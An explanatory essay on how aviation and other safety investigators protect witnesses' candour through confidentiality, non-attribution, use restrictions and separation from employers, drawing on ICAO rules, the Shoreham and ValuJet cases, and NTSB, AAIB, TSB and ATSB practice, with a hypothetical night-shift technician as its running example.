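# Candid Interviews after Accidents: How Investigators Keep Witnesses Apart from Their Employers

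## What a safety interview is for and why witnesses hold back

A safety investigation examines an accident or near miss only to prevent another one. In aviation, permanent public bodies usually do this work. They include the Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) in Britain, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), the Transportation Safety Board of Canada (TSB), and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in the United States. Their common rules come from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. Investigators examine wreckage, recordings and paperwork, and interview witnesses. A witness is anyone they interview about the event, including the pilot, controller or mechanic whose actions are in question.

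The witnesses who know the most about what went wrong often have the most to lose by describing it. Investigators therefore make promises about how witnesses' statements will be used, and they keep certain people out of the interview. Other high-hazard industries face the same difficulty, as do companies that develop AI, where the interviewer and the witness may have the same employer.

A hypothetical case illustrates the difficulty. A maintenance technician on a night shift has replaced an engine seal. The work card requires her to check for leaks by running the engine, opening the cowling and looking for oil. The aircraft is late, and her supervisor remarks that this type never leaks and that gate staff have already called twice. She signs for the check without doing it. A few hours later, the engine loses its oil during the climb and fails. The crew turns back, and several passengers break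 bones on the evacuation slides.

### Five inquiries into one event

The technician may now have to answer to five groups. Her employer can open a disciplinary case, the aviation regulator can take action against her licence, the police can open a criminal investigation, and the injured passengers can sue. The safety investigators will also want to interview her.

ICAO's *Manual on Protection of Safety Information* (2016) defines these inquiries separately. Employers take disciplinary action, which may cost an employee income. Regulators take administrative action, which may suspend or revoke a licence. Judicial proceedings settle criminal, labour or civil liability. A safety investigation does none of these things, and investigators who name a cause are not assigning fault.

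The employer, the regulator, the police and the passengers' lawyers all want to establish whether the technician signed for work she had not done, and each can then take action over it. A safety investigator starts from the false signature and asks why signing looked reasonable at four in the morning, whether another technician would have done the same, and whether one will do it tomorrow. ICAO's *Investigation of Human Factors in Accidents and Incidents* (1993), a guide for investigators, describes the task as explaining "WHY, not who was to blame". It also frees investigators from having to reach findings that would stand up in court.

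The same document can support both a safety finding and a criminal charge. In May 1996 ValuJet Flight 592 crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board, after a fire in its hold among oxygen generators that lacked their safety caps. The NTSB concluded that if a work card had required an inspector's signature after each task, an inspector might have noticed the missing caps. FAA (2022), the US regulator, reproduces the NTSB's conclusions.

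In June 1999 a Miami grand jury indicted the maintenance contractor SabreTech and three employees on charges that included conspiracy and false statements, according to *Mechanic in Sabre-Tech Case Indicted for Contempt of Court* (1999). Prosecutors said that two mechanics had signed for caps they had not fitted, and the grand jury accused the maintenance director of pressing workers to skip steps and swear that they had done them. The Los Angeles Times (1999) reported that the conspiracy charges carried up to 55 years in prison. A jury later acquitted the two employees who stood trial, but any mechanic who followed the case had learned that a signature could lead to criminal charges.

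### What recorders and logs leave out

Interviews can supply what the aircraft's recorders and the hangar's records leave out. In the invented case, the log holds a signature, a time and a card number. Engine data might show that nobody ran the engine that night, which would be enough to catch the technician out. But no record shows whether she believed the engine was dry or merely hoped so, whether she noticed anything odd about the seal, what the supervisor said, or whether the shift skips this check most nights.

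ICAO values flight data and cockpit recordings highly for reconstructing the sequence of events, but warns that accident reports too often stop at what happened and when. Where there is nothing measurable, interviews are the only source. The guide's list of possible interviewees goes well beyond the crew to include dispatchers, de-icing staff, former employers and the company's owner. The guide also points out that writing that a pilot broke a rule implies the rule was sound. Someone who works under the rule is usually the person to ask whether it was.

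A complete record can still mislead. In 1996, a mechanic at SabreTech's Orlando site reinstalled a repaired aircraft part as instructed but refused to sign the job card. The lead mechanic signed instead and the chief inspector stamped the card, the Los Angeles Times (1996) reported. Anyone who later read only the card would have seen that two people had approved the repair, but not that a mechanic had objected.

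Routine shortcuts and pressure from managers are the hardest things to find in written records, but a survey gives some evidence of how common they are. In late 1998 the Australian investigators posted a questionnaire to about 4,600 licensed aircraft maintenance engineers. ATSB (2001) reported that 1,359 replied and that 610 of them described a safety occurrence. Procedure shortcuts made up 16% of the unsafe acts, slightly less than memory lapses at 18%. Pressure was the most common contributing factor, present in 23.5% of occurrences. Many respondents thought that management accepted minor rule-breaking as necessary to get work out on time. One wrote that managers insisted on the procedures and then told staff "not to be obstructive and to use common sense".

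Two of the engineers' accounts resemble the invented technician's situation. In one, a team realised at the end of a shift that nobody had run an engine to check for oil leaks. They did the run in a hurry, without opening the cowling properly, and the engine ran out of oil after departure. In the other, an engineer certified a colleague's inspection from the ground. The work stands were gone and the panel looked secure from below, but it was missing when the aircraft landed.

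The percentages need to be read with care because fewer than three in ten engineers replied, those with something to report may have been more likely to reply, and the figures are nearly thirty years old. The engineers' accounts are harder to dismiss because they contain what a maintenance log would not. They gave these accounts in a survey that did not link reports to particular people or companies. It also found a widespread blame culture that discouraged staff from reporting incidents officially.

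### What a witness can lose, and four protections

ICAO reasons that if a witness's statement is used against her in disciplinary, civil, administrative or criminal proceedings, later witnesses will be reluctant to speak openly. This is an argument about incentives, not a measurement, but it is plausible. CSRA, a construction-safety research group at the University of Colorado, similarly warns that workers who fear blame become guarded in interviews.

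Witnesses may hold back to protect others as well as themselves. The technician may like her supervisor, and she may know that an honest account of the night shift will expose four other people who sign the same way. ICAO notes that friends and colleagues are often unwilling to speak candidly about someone who has died.

Investigators can offer the technician four protections against these losses: confidentiality, non-attribution, use restriction and separation. No single protection covers every loss.

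| What she could lose | Who could inflict the loss | Protection that bears on it most directly |
|---|---|---|
| Her job or her next promotion | Her employer | Separation during the interview, confidentiality afterwards |
| Her licence | The aviation regulator | Use restriction |
| Her liberty | Police, prosecutors, a criminal court | Use restriction |
| Money, in a lawsuit | Injured passengers and their insurers | Use restriction |
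| Her colleagues' goodwill | The people on her shift | Non-attribution |

**Confidentiality** means that the interviewer knows who spoke but limits who else may learn what was said. In its leaflet for witnesses, *The Investigation of Accidents or Incidents to Aircraft* (2019), Britain's AAIB undertakes not to give the police, the regulator or the witness's employer any personal details connected with a statement unless the High Court orders it to. By contrast, the US Forest Service's *Accident Investigation Guide* (2005) instructs investigators to tell witnesses that they cannot assure confidentiality.

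**Non-attribution** means that investigators may use a witness's account in a report, but not in a way that identifies the witness. Social researchers often treat this as part of confidentiality, as *The Management of Confidentiality and Anonymity in Social Research*, by Wiles and colleagues, does. It helps to keep the two separate here, because an accident investigator intends to publish what the technician knows but not her name.

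Leaving out a name may do little to hide a person's identity. ATSB omits names from its reports but often gives a person's position, such as pilot in command or locomotive driver, so that readers can follow events. Saunders, Kitzinger and Kitzinger (2015), in *Anonymising interview data*, describe the same problem in research on families of brain-injured patients, where people close to a setting can recognise a speaker despite a changed name. Everyone at the technician's hangar will know who signed the card, but non-attribution can still keep them from learning which of the six people on shift told investigators about the supervisor's remark.

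A **use restriction** is a rule that nobody may use a statement against the person who made it in discipline, licensing or court. An older version of ICAO's *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* called such uses "inappropriate use" and included maintenance technicians among the staff concerned. In Australia, investigators can compel a witness to answer, but ATSB explains that an incriminating answer given under that compulsion is inadmissible against her in civil and criminal proceedings. Canadian law also restricts the use of statements in disciplinary hearings, according to TSB's *Preparing for a Transportation Safety Board of Canada interview*, though a court or a coroner may still order a statement's release. The restriction covers only what the witness says, so police who obtain the engine data by their own means can still use it to build a case.

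**Separation** means keeping managers, the employer and its lawyers out of the interview and away from its record. Use restriction alone leaves a gap. An employer barred from quoting a statement at a disciplinary hearing can still hold it against the witness when drawing up the roster or choosing the next shift leader, and doesn't have to explain why it didn't promote someone. The surest remedy is to keep the employer from hearing the statement. The AAIB lets a witness bring a friend for emotional support, but not a manager or company legal adviser who is there for the company's interests.

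### Why an interview cannot be anonymous

People often say "anonymous" when they mean "confidential". An account is anonymous only if nobody, including the person who collects it, knows who gave it. eCampusOntario, in a textbook passage on research ethics, points out that this is impossible in a face-to-face interview because the interviewer has to know whom she is meeting. An investigator who promises an interviewee anonymity therefore can't keep that promise, and a careful witness may wonder whether the rest of the offer is reliable.

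People can stay anonymous by sending a letter or an unsigned form, but the recipient then cannot go back to ask what they saw or test their account against someone else's. After the disputed repair at SabreTech's Orlando site, two workers who had not taken part in it wrote anonymously to the general manager. He called a staff meeting, declared the company's commitment to safety and concluded that the repair was acceptable, the Los Angeles Times reported. Investigators need to question witnesses and check their accounts against each other, and AAIB warns witnesses that it may want to speak to them again.

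### Four conversations with the technician

Suppose the witness's supervisor talks to her first, on the morning after the accident. He asks whether the check was all right, and she says yes, it was dry. Both know this isn't true, but he writes her appraisals and his own remark is part of what happened, so neither has a reason to say more. Assurances from him would not help much, because she is afraid of him. Separation changes her answer by having someone else ask the question, and confidentiality keeps the supervisor from reading her reply a month later.

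The company's lawyer politely asks the technician whether she followed the procedure. "I did it the way we always do it," she says. This is true, and she hopes he won't ask what that way is. The lawyer acts for the company, which may do better in a lawsuit if one technician ignored a clear instruction than if a whole shift did so with a supervisor's approval. If he also sits in on her safety interview, she will give the investigator the same careful answer. Interviewing her without him lets her explain that she and her coworkers always sign without following the procedure.

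She sensibly tells a police officer that she wants legal advice before answering anything. The four protections don't make her more forthcoming with the police, and they aren't meant to. A use restriction matters because it stops an interview with the safety investigator from becoming, in effect, a police interview.

Then the outside investigator arrives. If he promises nothing, he should expect roughly the answer the supervisor got, perhaps with a remark about how busy the night was. If the protections are in place and she believes in them, she can say that she never ran the engine and that the supervisor mentioned the gate. If her statements won't be attributed to her, she may also tell him what she would least like her colleagues to trace to her, that most of the shift signs for that check without seeing it done when an aircraft is late. The investigator can then ask why the schedule leaves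 no time for an engine run, and whether other aircraft are flying with the same unchecked seal.

To speak candidly, a witness must also believe in the protections. ICAO observes that people who feel threatened by an investigator may withhold valuable information, and it advises investigators to explain openly at the start that the aim is to prevent a recurrence.

All four protections concern what happens to the technician's words, while a related idea, just culture, concerns what happens to her for the act itself. *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) defines just culture as one that does not punish front-line staff for actions in keeping with their experience and training, but does not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. The technician's case is hard to classify because she knew the signature was false but had reason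 to think her supervisor wanted it. A student thesis, *A system safety perspective of 'Gross Negligence'* (2023), concludes that Europe cannot realistically expect one shared understanding of where acceptable behaviour ends.

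## Laws that limit what may be done with a witness's words

An investigator can promise to keep a witness's statement confidential, but the promise does not bind a judge. If a prosecutor or an injured passenger's lawyer asks for the statement, whether it stays confidential depends on legislation. In aviation, much of that legislation follows paragraph 5.12 of Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that created ICAO.

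### Why the rules exist

The rule rests on ICAO's argument that later witnesses will say less if someone uses a statement against the witness who gave it. Investigators may then miss a cause, leaving it to produce another accident. ICAO's note beside the rule in *Annex 13* (2024) says only that people may stop speaking openly to investigators, not that they will.

ICAO offers modest evidence for that step. It cites the "law of effect", a textbook principle in psychology that people repeat what turned out well for them and avoid what turned out badly. It also cites a remark in a review of air traffic control and other industries that people are reluctant to implicate themselves or a colleague. Neither compares what witnesses told investigators before and after a court released somebody's statement. ICAO adds that a decision-maker may rely on what people in the industry say about their own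 concerns, and those people have an interest in the answer.

Many investigators can legally compel witnesses to answer, but ICAO points out that a compelled witness still controls how much she says and how useful it is. A technician could answer every question truthfully and never mention that most of her shift signs for the same check without seeing it done, because nobody knew to ask.

### The balancing test, step by step

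Paragraph 5.12 bars the country running an investigation from releasing certain records for any purpose other than investigation, unless an authority it has designated decides that disclosure or use "outweighs the likely adverse domestic and international impact" on that investigation or a later one. ICAO calls that decision the balancing test. The rule covers every statement that investigators take, along with cockpit voice and image recordings, air traffic control recordings, medical and private information, communications between people operating the aircraft, the investigators' own analysis and the draft report.

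ICAO adopted the current framework in February 2016 and put the procedure in an appendix. In March 2026 its Council adopted another amendment to Annex 13, which applies from November 2028. The changes that ICAO announced concern conflicts of interest and investigators' access to evidence, and do not affect the protection of statements.

Suppose the injured passengers sue the airline and their lawyers ask the investigators for the technician's statement. Who decides whether to release it depends on the public interest the request serves. Here that interest is the administration of justice, so a court would normally decide. A newspaper's request under a freedom of information law might go to an administrative body. If the aviation regulator asked, the investigators could decide, provided they were independent of the regulator. A legislature can also weigh the interests once for a whole class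 of records and write the result into law. Curiosity about what a witness said generally doesn't justify release.

Next, the court confirms that the rule covers the record. Cockpit recordings are protected whoever holds them, but a witness statement is protected only while the investigators hold or control it. Paragraph 5.12 therefore does not cover what the technician told her supervisor on the morning after the accident, or anything she wrote for the airline's own inquiry.

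The court then sends the lawyers to the original source, if there is one. For the maintenance log, that is the airline. ICAO recommends that investigators keep only copies where they can, so that the originals stay available to everyone else. For the statement, it is the technician. The lawyers can call her as a witness, but she will have whatever rights that court gives her, and her answers may be much shorter than those she gave investigators.

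Before weighing anything, the court must also find that the case depends on a disputed fact that nobody can establish without the record. This condition applies to criminal, civil, administrative and disciplinary proceedings. If the lawyers want to prove that nobody ran the engine, the request fails because the engine data will show that. But if they want to prove that the supervisor mentioned the waiting gate, and he denies it, the witness's statement may be the only contemporary account, so the request goes on to the next step.

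Only now does the court weigh the two sides. Annex 13 lists nine factors, and ICAO tells decision-makers that not all will matter in every case. They include:

- why investigators created the record, and what the person asking for it intends to do with it
- whether release would harm someone's rights or interests, and whether the person it concerns has agreed
- whether a judge could limit the damage, for example with a closed hearing, a summary or the removal of names
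- whether someone urgently needs the record to prevent a serious risk to health or life
- whether it reasonably indicates gross negligence, wilful misconduct or criminal intent

ICAO gives no formula for combining these factors. It says that breaking an assurance of confidentiality would foreseeably damage later investigations, so an investigator who promises too much may create the harm that the court has to weigh. But ICAO sees little risk in releasing a record if everyone it concerns agrees.

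The factor on gross negligence and wilful misconduct is the hardest to reconcile with the theory behind the rule. A witness who did nothing wrong has little to fear from disclosure. But the technician knowingly signed for a check she hadn't done, and a court could read that as wilful misconduct, which would count towards releasing her statement. The test therefore gives the least assurance to the witnesses who most need it before they will talk. This is defensible, since few people would accept a rule that sheltered a saboteur, but an investigator cannot honestly promise the technician that her statement will stay confidential.

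Requests from the regulator are also awkward because safety is at stake on both sides. If the technician's statement suggests that other aircraft are flying with unchecked seals, the regulator has good reason to want to know today, but it might also suspend her licence. ICAO admits that there may be no simple answer and asks the decision-maker to establish whether a serious risk would arise without the record. Investigators can often avoid the conflict by warning the regulator about the seals without handing over the interview.

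Finally, the decision-maker records its reasons. ICAO recommends drafting them before the decision is final, because reasons written afterwards are too easily shaped to fit the result. ICAO also wants later decision-makers to use them as precedents, so that people can predict what will happen to a record before they help create it.

That predictability is still limited. The technician gives her interview within days, but the ruling on her statement may come years later. ICAO's public list of decisions by courts and other authorities has 21 entries from six countries, and several of those concern cockpit recordings or final reports, not interviews.

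The final report has no protection under paragraph 5.12, because it is meant for the public. Investigators may include parts of a statement when they need them for the analysis, but they may not disclose names. ICAO recommends that countries consider keeping these reports out of trials about blame. England has not excluded them, and in 2014 its Court of Appeal let relatives of a man killed in a light aircraft rely on the AAIB's report in their claim against the pilot.

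### Shoreham: the test in use

On 22 August 2015 a Hawker Hunter, a jet about sixty years old, crashed onto the A27 road during a stunt at an air show at Shoreham, on the south coast of England. Eleven people died. The pilot, Andrew Hill, survived with injuries. The aircraft had two cameras in the cockpit but no flight recorder. The AAIB and Sussex Police both opened investigations, and by the time of the court hearing the police had taken about 330 statements of their own.

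The AAIB's *Shoreham High Court Judgment* records that the police also asked for what the pilot had told AAIB investigators and for film of the flight that the AAIB held. They also wanted technical material that the inquiry had produced. The High Court's judgment in *Sussex Police v Secretary of State for Transport & Anor* (2016) describes the application as apparently the first of its kind in England and Wales.

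Two sets of rules applied to the police's request for the records. Regulations from 1996 let only the High Court release such records, so the police had to withdraw an earlier attempt in the Crown Court. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2010), which then bound Britain, keeps safety investigations separate from any proceedings about blame. Its Article 14, as the High Court quoted it, bars the use of witness statements, and of records that identify witnesses, for anything except safety investigation. A court or other competent authority may allow disclosure if the benefits outweigh the harm to the current or any future safety investigation, but it may release only what is strictly necessary. The police accepted that the law protected everything they wanted, and all sides agreed on the test.

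The parties disagreed about how much weight to give the competing interests. The police relied on the public interest in investigating a possible crime. The Secretary of State for Transport, whose department includes the AAIB, left the decision to the court but argued that disclosure would significantly harm future investigations. The pilots' union BALPA opposed the police outright. It argued that the police should first have to meet the ordinary statutory conditions for obtaining confidential material, or that failure to meet those conditions should at least count heavily against release.

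The court released the film but refused to release the pilot's statements. IBTimes UK's *Shoreham air crash* quoted the judges' view that releasing everything could have "a serious and obvious chilling effect" on later AAIB investigations. The judges treated this as common sense and did not require anyone to measure it. Their reasoning is easy to follow in the pilot's case, because AAIB inspectors can summon a witness and require answers. The police were asking for what a suspect had told officials who could compel him to speak, and they had also interviewed him themselves.

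The film raised less difficulty, because filming does not depend on anyone's candour. Its release might discourage other display pilots from fitting cameras, but it gives them no new reason to hold back in an interview. A Scottish judge had made a similar distinction in 2015, when he ordered the release of a helicopter's cockpit voice and flight data recording to prosecutors and said that he was setting no precedent. On the day of the Shoreham ruling, a senior detective said that the force accepted the court's reasons, according to Brighton and Hove News' *Police denied access to Shoreham airshow crash pilot's statements* (2016).

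Prosecutors showed the film to a jury, and the defence argued that some cognitive impairment might have affected the pilot's flying. The jury acquitted him on all counts on 8 March 2019. Limits on further use can tip the balancing test towards release, and in this first English case the court's order required the police to return the footage after the trial. They returned it but kept copies. The Chief Constable later accepted that this was a serious breach, as the High Court recorded.

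### What prosecutors and bereaved families lose

People who want these records opened have serious arguments. Investigators often reach a witness early, while her memory is fresh and before she has settled on a version of events. If the technician admits the false signature to investigators and denies it at a trial, the jury decides without hearing the admission. Withholding records can hurt an innocent defendant just as much. A supervisor wrongly accused of ordering the technician to sign might need the statement of a colleague who overheard them. ICAO counts the right to a fair trial among the reasons for release. It also accepts that anyone who wants to withhold a record that bears on a disputed fact in a serious case may need strong arguments.

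Bereaved families also object that the law keeps investigators' interviews from courts and inquests, which they depend on to establish responsibility because safety reports assign no blame. After a fatal helicopter crash in County Longford in 1999, the victims' family received the investigators' draft report and asked the Irish High Court for all the records behind it. They argued that they could not comment on the draft without seeing the evidence.

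A family denied a witness's statement also suffers a certain loss, while the harm to future investigations from releasing it is only predicted, and judges do not always accept the prediction. After an Air France jet ran off the runway at Toronto in 2005, an Ontario judge in the resulting litigation ordered the release of its cockpit voice recording. He doubted that the order would stop pilots from talking to each other on the flight deck, and the province's appeal court upheld his decision in 2010. His reasoning applies only partly to interviews, because pilots have to talk to each other to fly the aircraft, whereas a witness can leave out the shift's bad habits without anyone noticing.

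Investigators can reasonably respond to concerns about lost evidence by pointing out that the police remain free to examine wreckage, hire experts and question the same people, as they did at Shoreham. And if witnesses speak freely only because the law protects them, prosecutors who can't use their candid statements lose nothing they would otherwise have had.

This reply is strongest when the police want to use a witness's words against her. It is weaker when her statement would help clear somebody else or show that an airline's schedule left no time for engine runs. A law could treat these cases differently by letting a court release the statement but forbidding its use against her.

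English courts have firmly limited what coroners, the officials who hold inquests into unexplained deaths, can obtain from accident investigators. In a 2016 case from Norfolk, the High Court quashed a coroner's demands for AAIB material and the fines she had imposed on its Chief Inspector. According to UK Inquest Law Blog's *A coroner may not use protected material from an aircrash investigation*, a coroner cannot obtain such material without evidence that the AAIB's investigation was defective. That exception addresses the most serious concern, that secrecy could hide a bad investigation, though a coroner may struggle to find the defect without seeing the records.

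The coroner at the Shoreham inquest wanted to use the cockpit film, which a jury had already watched in open court, but in 2022 the High Court ruled that she could not. The rule's justification, that it protects candour, seems weak here, because it is hard to see how a second viewing would have discouraged future witnesses from speaking openly. ICAO does ask investigators to support families in other ways, by briefing them during the investigation and telling them the conclusions before the public. This may be kind, but it does not let families test the conclusions.

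### Settling more of the balance in advance

Some statutes leave less to a judge's discretion, including Canada's accident investigation statute. Its section 30 makes a witness's statement to the TSB privileged and protects the witness's identity to the same extent. A court or coroner asked for the statement examines it in private, hears from the TSB and may order its release if the proper administration of justice outweighs the privilege. This test resembles the one in Annex 13, but section 30 also bars use of the statement against the witness in legal or disciplinary proceedings, with narrow exceptions such as perjury. The passengers might therefore obtain the technician's statement to show that the supervisor had pressed her, but her employer still could not use it to discipline her. Article 14 of the European regulation has no separate ban of this kind.

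Australia's Transport Safety Investigation Act 2003 lets investigators compel witnesses to answer questions and, in return, restricts how the answers may be used. The Act also treats witness statements as restricted information. They can be disclosed in a civil case only if the ATSB first certifies that disclosure is unlikely to interfere with an investigation, and the court then finds that the interests of justice outweigh the likely harm. The ATSB can therefore block disclosure by withholding the certificate.

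Even when a law bans quoting a statement, the police may still be able to use it to find other evidence. If the technician says where she left the old seal, for example, they can go and find it. One of the model clauses that ICAO offers legislators, written for cockpit recordings, excludes anything obtained as a "direct or indirect result" of using the recording. Lawyers call this protection against derivative use. For an interview, it may matter more than the ban on quotation, because a good interview mostly produces leads.

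The US armed forces investigate accidents twice, so they have less need to weigh witnesses' confidentiality against outsiders' need for evidence. After a serious Air Force crash, one board investigates for safety alone. It takes unsworn statements and promises witnesses that nobody will use those statements for any other purpose. A separate board gathers evidence for lawsuits, discipline and the public, and its witnesses testify under oath. Outsiders can use what the second board collects, so they lose less when they are refused the first board's interviews.

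Courts gave that promise legal protection. In *Machin v. Zuckert* (1963), the survivor of a bomber crash was suing a propeller manufacturer and wanted the Air Force's investigation report. The federal appeals court in Washington protected the board's deliberations and testimony that the Air Force had obtained by promising confidentiality. It did not give the same protection to the mechanics' factual findings about the wreckage, because releasing them would not necessarily discourage witnesses.

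In *United States v. Weber Aircraft* (1984), the Supreme Court stopped litigants from using the Freedom of Information Act to get around that ruling. An Air Force pilot who was severely injured when he ejected from his aircraft had sued the makers of the ejection equipment. The makers filed a request under the Act for his confidential statement and that of the airman who had maintained his parachute gear. The court unanimously held that a litigant could not use a public records request to obtain statements that were unavailable through the ordinary exchange of evidence in a lawsuit.

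Running two boards is expensive, and witnesses must give their account twice. The second account may be as guarded as one given to a company's lawyer. But the design lets investigators tell a witness honestly at the start whether her account will be protected, so she doesn't have to guess how a judge will weigh confidentiality against disclosure years later.

England applies the same idea to hospitals. The Health and Care Act 2022 created the Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which can require people to attend interviews but may not name them in its reports without their consent. Disclosing its protected material is generally an offence. The High Court can order release, but must weigh the effect on patient safety and the risk of deterring people from giving information to later investigations. In aviation, the UK Government's *The Civil Aviation (Investigation of Air Accidents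 and Incidents) Regulations 2018* (2018) likewise prohibit inspectors, and anyone to whom an inspector has passed a record, from knowingly contravening Article 14.

### The American case for publishing interviews

The NTSB, by contrast, usually places transcripts or summaries of its interviews in a public docket, an online file of the evidence behind each investigation, and often leaves the witness's name on them. The United States has formally notified ICAO that its practice differs from paragraph 5.12. American law requires public disclosure of the facts and circumstances of civil aviation accidents, and courts can order the release of records without considering the effect on later investigations.

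| Investigators | Can they compel an answer? | Main limit on using the statement | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's AAIB | Yes | High Court balancing test | Final report |
| Canada's TSB | Yes | Privilege, and a ban on use against the witness | Whatever the TSB considers necessary for safety |
| Australia's ATSB | Yes, even if the answer incriminates | Inadmissible against the witness | Final report |
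| US Air Force safety board | It relies mainly on a promise | Privilege recognised by the courts | Facts, largely through the second board |
| England's health investigators | Yes | Disclosure is generally an offence unless the High Court orders it | Final report, with no names unless people agree |
| NTSB | Yes, by subpoena | Few limits on interviews | Interview transcripts or summaries |

Under American law, the NTSB may not publish cockpit audio, although it can publish the relevant parts of a transcript. A court that allows the recording to be used in a lawsuit must forbid its publication. Litigants may not use the NTSB's conclusions about probable cause as evidence in a claim for damages, but that ban does not cover the facts its investigators collect, including witnesses' accounts.

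The argument for this openness is that it lets others check the investigators' work. An investigation authority can misread a witness, or lean towards an explanation that suits the government that funds it. When the interviews are public, a manufacturer, a union or a bereaved relative can compare the findings with what people said. Another witness may read the docket and come forward with a correction. Airlines elsewhere can learn from the evidence without waiting for the final report. When the file is closed, all of them have to trust the authority, and ICAO itself noted in 2026 that the public now expects more transparency from investigations.

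The NTSB's record also counts against the strongest version of the chilling argument, that investigators cannot work without secrecy. Pilots and mechanics know that the NTSB publishes interviews, yet they still give them, and its investigations still find causes. If disclosure reliably silenced witnesses, American investigations should be visibly worse than Canadian ones, and nobody has shown that they are. But investigators might still learn more if interviews were kept secret. A transcript doesn't show what a witness chose to leave out, and an investigation can identify a failed seal without learning why a whole shift stopped checking it.

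Publishing the transcript of the technician's interview would undo most of the protection she gained from speaking apart from her employer, because her supervisor could read it when the docket opened. Her airline might learn what she said even sooner, because the NTSB lets the companies involved supply staff to its investigations.

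## Who may sit in the room

A technician who has to explain a false signature will probably not want to do it alone. FindLaw's *OSHA Kicks Out Employers during Interviews* notes that employees often want someone with them so that an inspector's questions do not pressure or trick them. But often the employer has sent the people who offer to come. A manager or company lawyer may calm the technician and then tell the company what she said.

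A companion can change a witness's answers just by hearing them. He also hears the questions, which show what the investigators suspect, so he can help the company prepare its next witness. How much of this he is likely to do depends mainly on whom he answers to.

### Five people who might attend

The technician's manager is the easiest person to rule out. He writes her appraisals, and she knows before she starts talking that even a decent manager has to act if he learns about the shift's habit of signing. He may also steer her unintentionally by supplying the official version whenever she hesitates.

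A company lawyer knows the procedures and can stop an investigator from misreading an answer, but his client is the company and he will normally report back to it. Ginsburg (1991) writes in *Professional Reactor Operator Society v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that company lawyers at American nuclear plants had announced that they "would relate to the company all that took place in the interviews".

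The technician's own lawyer owes her loyalty and must keep what he hears confidential. He can still make the interview less useful, because the safest advice for someone who may face prosecution is often to say nothing. A careful lawyer would first check whether the law restricts the use of her answers. If it does, he can advise her to talk, so the protections for statements affect his advice as well as her willingness to speak.

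A union representative knows the witness's job and has no power over her pay. But he also represents the colleagues she might expose, and he will see them at work the next day. In the United States, a unionised employee can insist on a union representative when her employer questions her and she reasonably fears discipline. The Supreme Court recognised this right in *Weingarten* (1975), but the right applies to interviews by the employer, not by a government investigator.

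Another company's technical expert, such as an engineer from the engine manufacturer, cannot discipline a technician who is interviewed about a leaking seal. He may ask the best questions, since he knows how the seal fails. But he has a reason to prefer evidence that she skipped a check, which would suggest a maintenance error, to evidence that the seal would have leaked anyway, which would suggest a design fault. He can favour the first explanation by asking about the manual and not about the seal.

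### When the company's lawyer seems to be hers

The company may offer to let its lawyer represent the technician too, which is called joint representation. It costs her nothing and works well as long as she and the company want the same thing. But joint clients ordinarily can't keep relevant secrets from each other. If she tells the lawyer privately that her supervisor mentioned the waiting gate, he may have to tell the company. If the company then decides to blame her, he can't argue for both of them and will usually have to withdraw when she most needs a lawyer.

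More often, the company's lawyer does not represent the witness, but she assumes that he does. American lawyers are supposed to correct this assumption with an Upjohn warning, named after a 1981 Supreme Court decision. After accountants found that a foreign subsidiary of Upjohn, a drug company, had paid government officials, Upjohn's lawyers sent managers a questionnaire and interviewed staff. The tax authorities demanded the results. The court held that attorney-client privilege covered what employees had told the lawyers, even if they were not senior executives. The privilege did not cover the underlying facts, so the government could still question the employees itself.

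This privilege belongs to the company. A lawyer who gives the warning therefore tells the employee at the start that he represents the company and not her. He explains that their conversation is privileged, but that only the company can waive the privilege and give her words to others, including a prosecutor. If the airline decided to hand over his notes of the technician's interview in the hope of more lenient treatment, she could not use the company's privilege to stop it.

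The company's lawyer has to warn an employee that the company will decide what happens to her words. The warning is honest, and an employee who understands it has good reason to say less. A safety investigator, by contrast, tries to assure her that other people can do little with what she says.

### How an airline can attend an NTSB interview

NTSB's *Representation during an interview*, section 831.7 of its regulations, lets anyone the American agency interviews bring one representative of their choice, who may be a lawyer. The representative may support and advise the witness but may not add to the testimony or "advocate for the interests of a witness's other affiliations", such as an employer. An investigator can remove a representative who breaks these conditions. The agency's marine rule, NTSB's *Representation during an interview* (2017), is nearly identical.

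These conditions restrict what a representative does in the interview but don't limit whom he works for. The technician could bring the airline's lawyer, who could sit silently, comply with every condition and still brief the airline that evening. Britain's AAIB would turn such a lawyer away.

The airline can also get into the interview room without relying on the technician. Under the party system, the NTSB invites organisations whose staff, operations or products were involved in an accident to supply technical specialists. Here, those organisations would probably include the airline, the engine manufacturer and the mechanics' union. The specialists join working groups led by NTSB investigators, and they commonly sit in on their group's interviews and ask questions. The NTSB gains expertise it could not afford to keep on staff, and a company that helps establish the facts may find it harder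 to dispute them later.

The agreement that party representatives sign with the NTSB excludes anyone who holds a legal position or represents claimants. This bars the airline's lawyer from the team but not its head of maintenance.

The NTSB also limits what party staff can pass on. The rules published in NTSB (2014) let them give their own organisations information needed for prevention or repairs. Otherwise, they needed the lead investigator's approval to tell even a colleague outside the investigation anything the agency had not yet released. This exception for prevention and repairs is sensible, because an airline with other unchecked seals needs to know at once. But it also covers the technician's most sensitive admission, since a maintenance department can hardly fix a habit of false signatures without hearing about it. NTSB's *Investigation Procedures* (2017) later revised the regulations,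 but no limit on passing on information can help her if her own manager is in the working group.

### Workplace inspectors and the loggers who refused to talk

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces workplace safety law and can fine employers, so its inspections are not safety investigations in the sense used here. However, its inspectors have a power that accident investigators might want. The law authorises them to "question privately" any employer, owner, operator, agent or employee, according to J. J. Keller's *Is a company required to let OSHA privately interview an employee* (2025). OSHA's manual tells inspectors to interview non-managers in private whatever the employer prefers.

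Although the statute covers managers too, employers generally expect to have a lawyer present when OSHA interviews one, because a manager's words can count against the company. Fisher Phillips' *Preparing for an OSHA Interview Under the Current Administration*, a law firm's advice to employers, warns that OSHA depends on managers' admissions to show that a company knew about a hazard. If OSHA were investigating the night shift, the technician could speak to investigators alone while her supervisor sat beside the company's lawyer. The distinction makes legal sense, but a junior supervisor under pressure from the gate may be as afraid of his employer as she is.

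An employee can refuse a voluntary OSHA interview, end it early or ask for a union representative, according to National Law Review. SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, adds that she can decline if the inspector won't admit the person she has chosen to accompany her, and that she has a right to a lawyer if OSHA issues her a subpoena, a legal order to appear.

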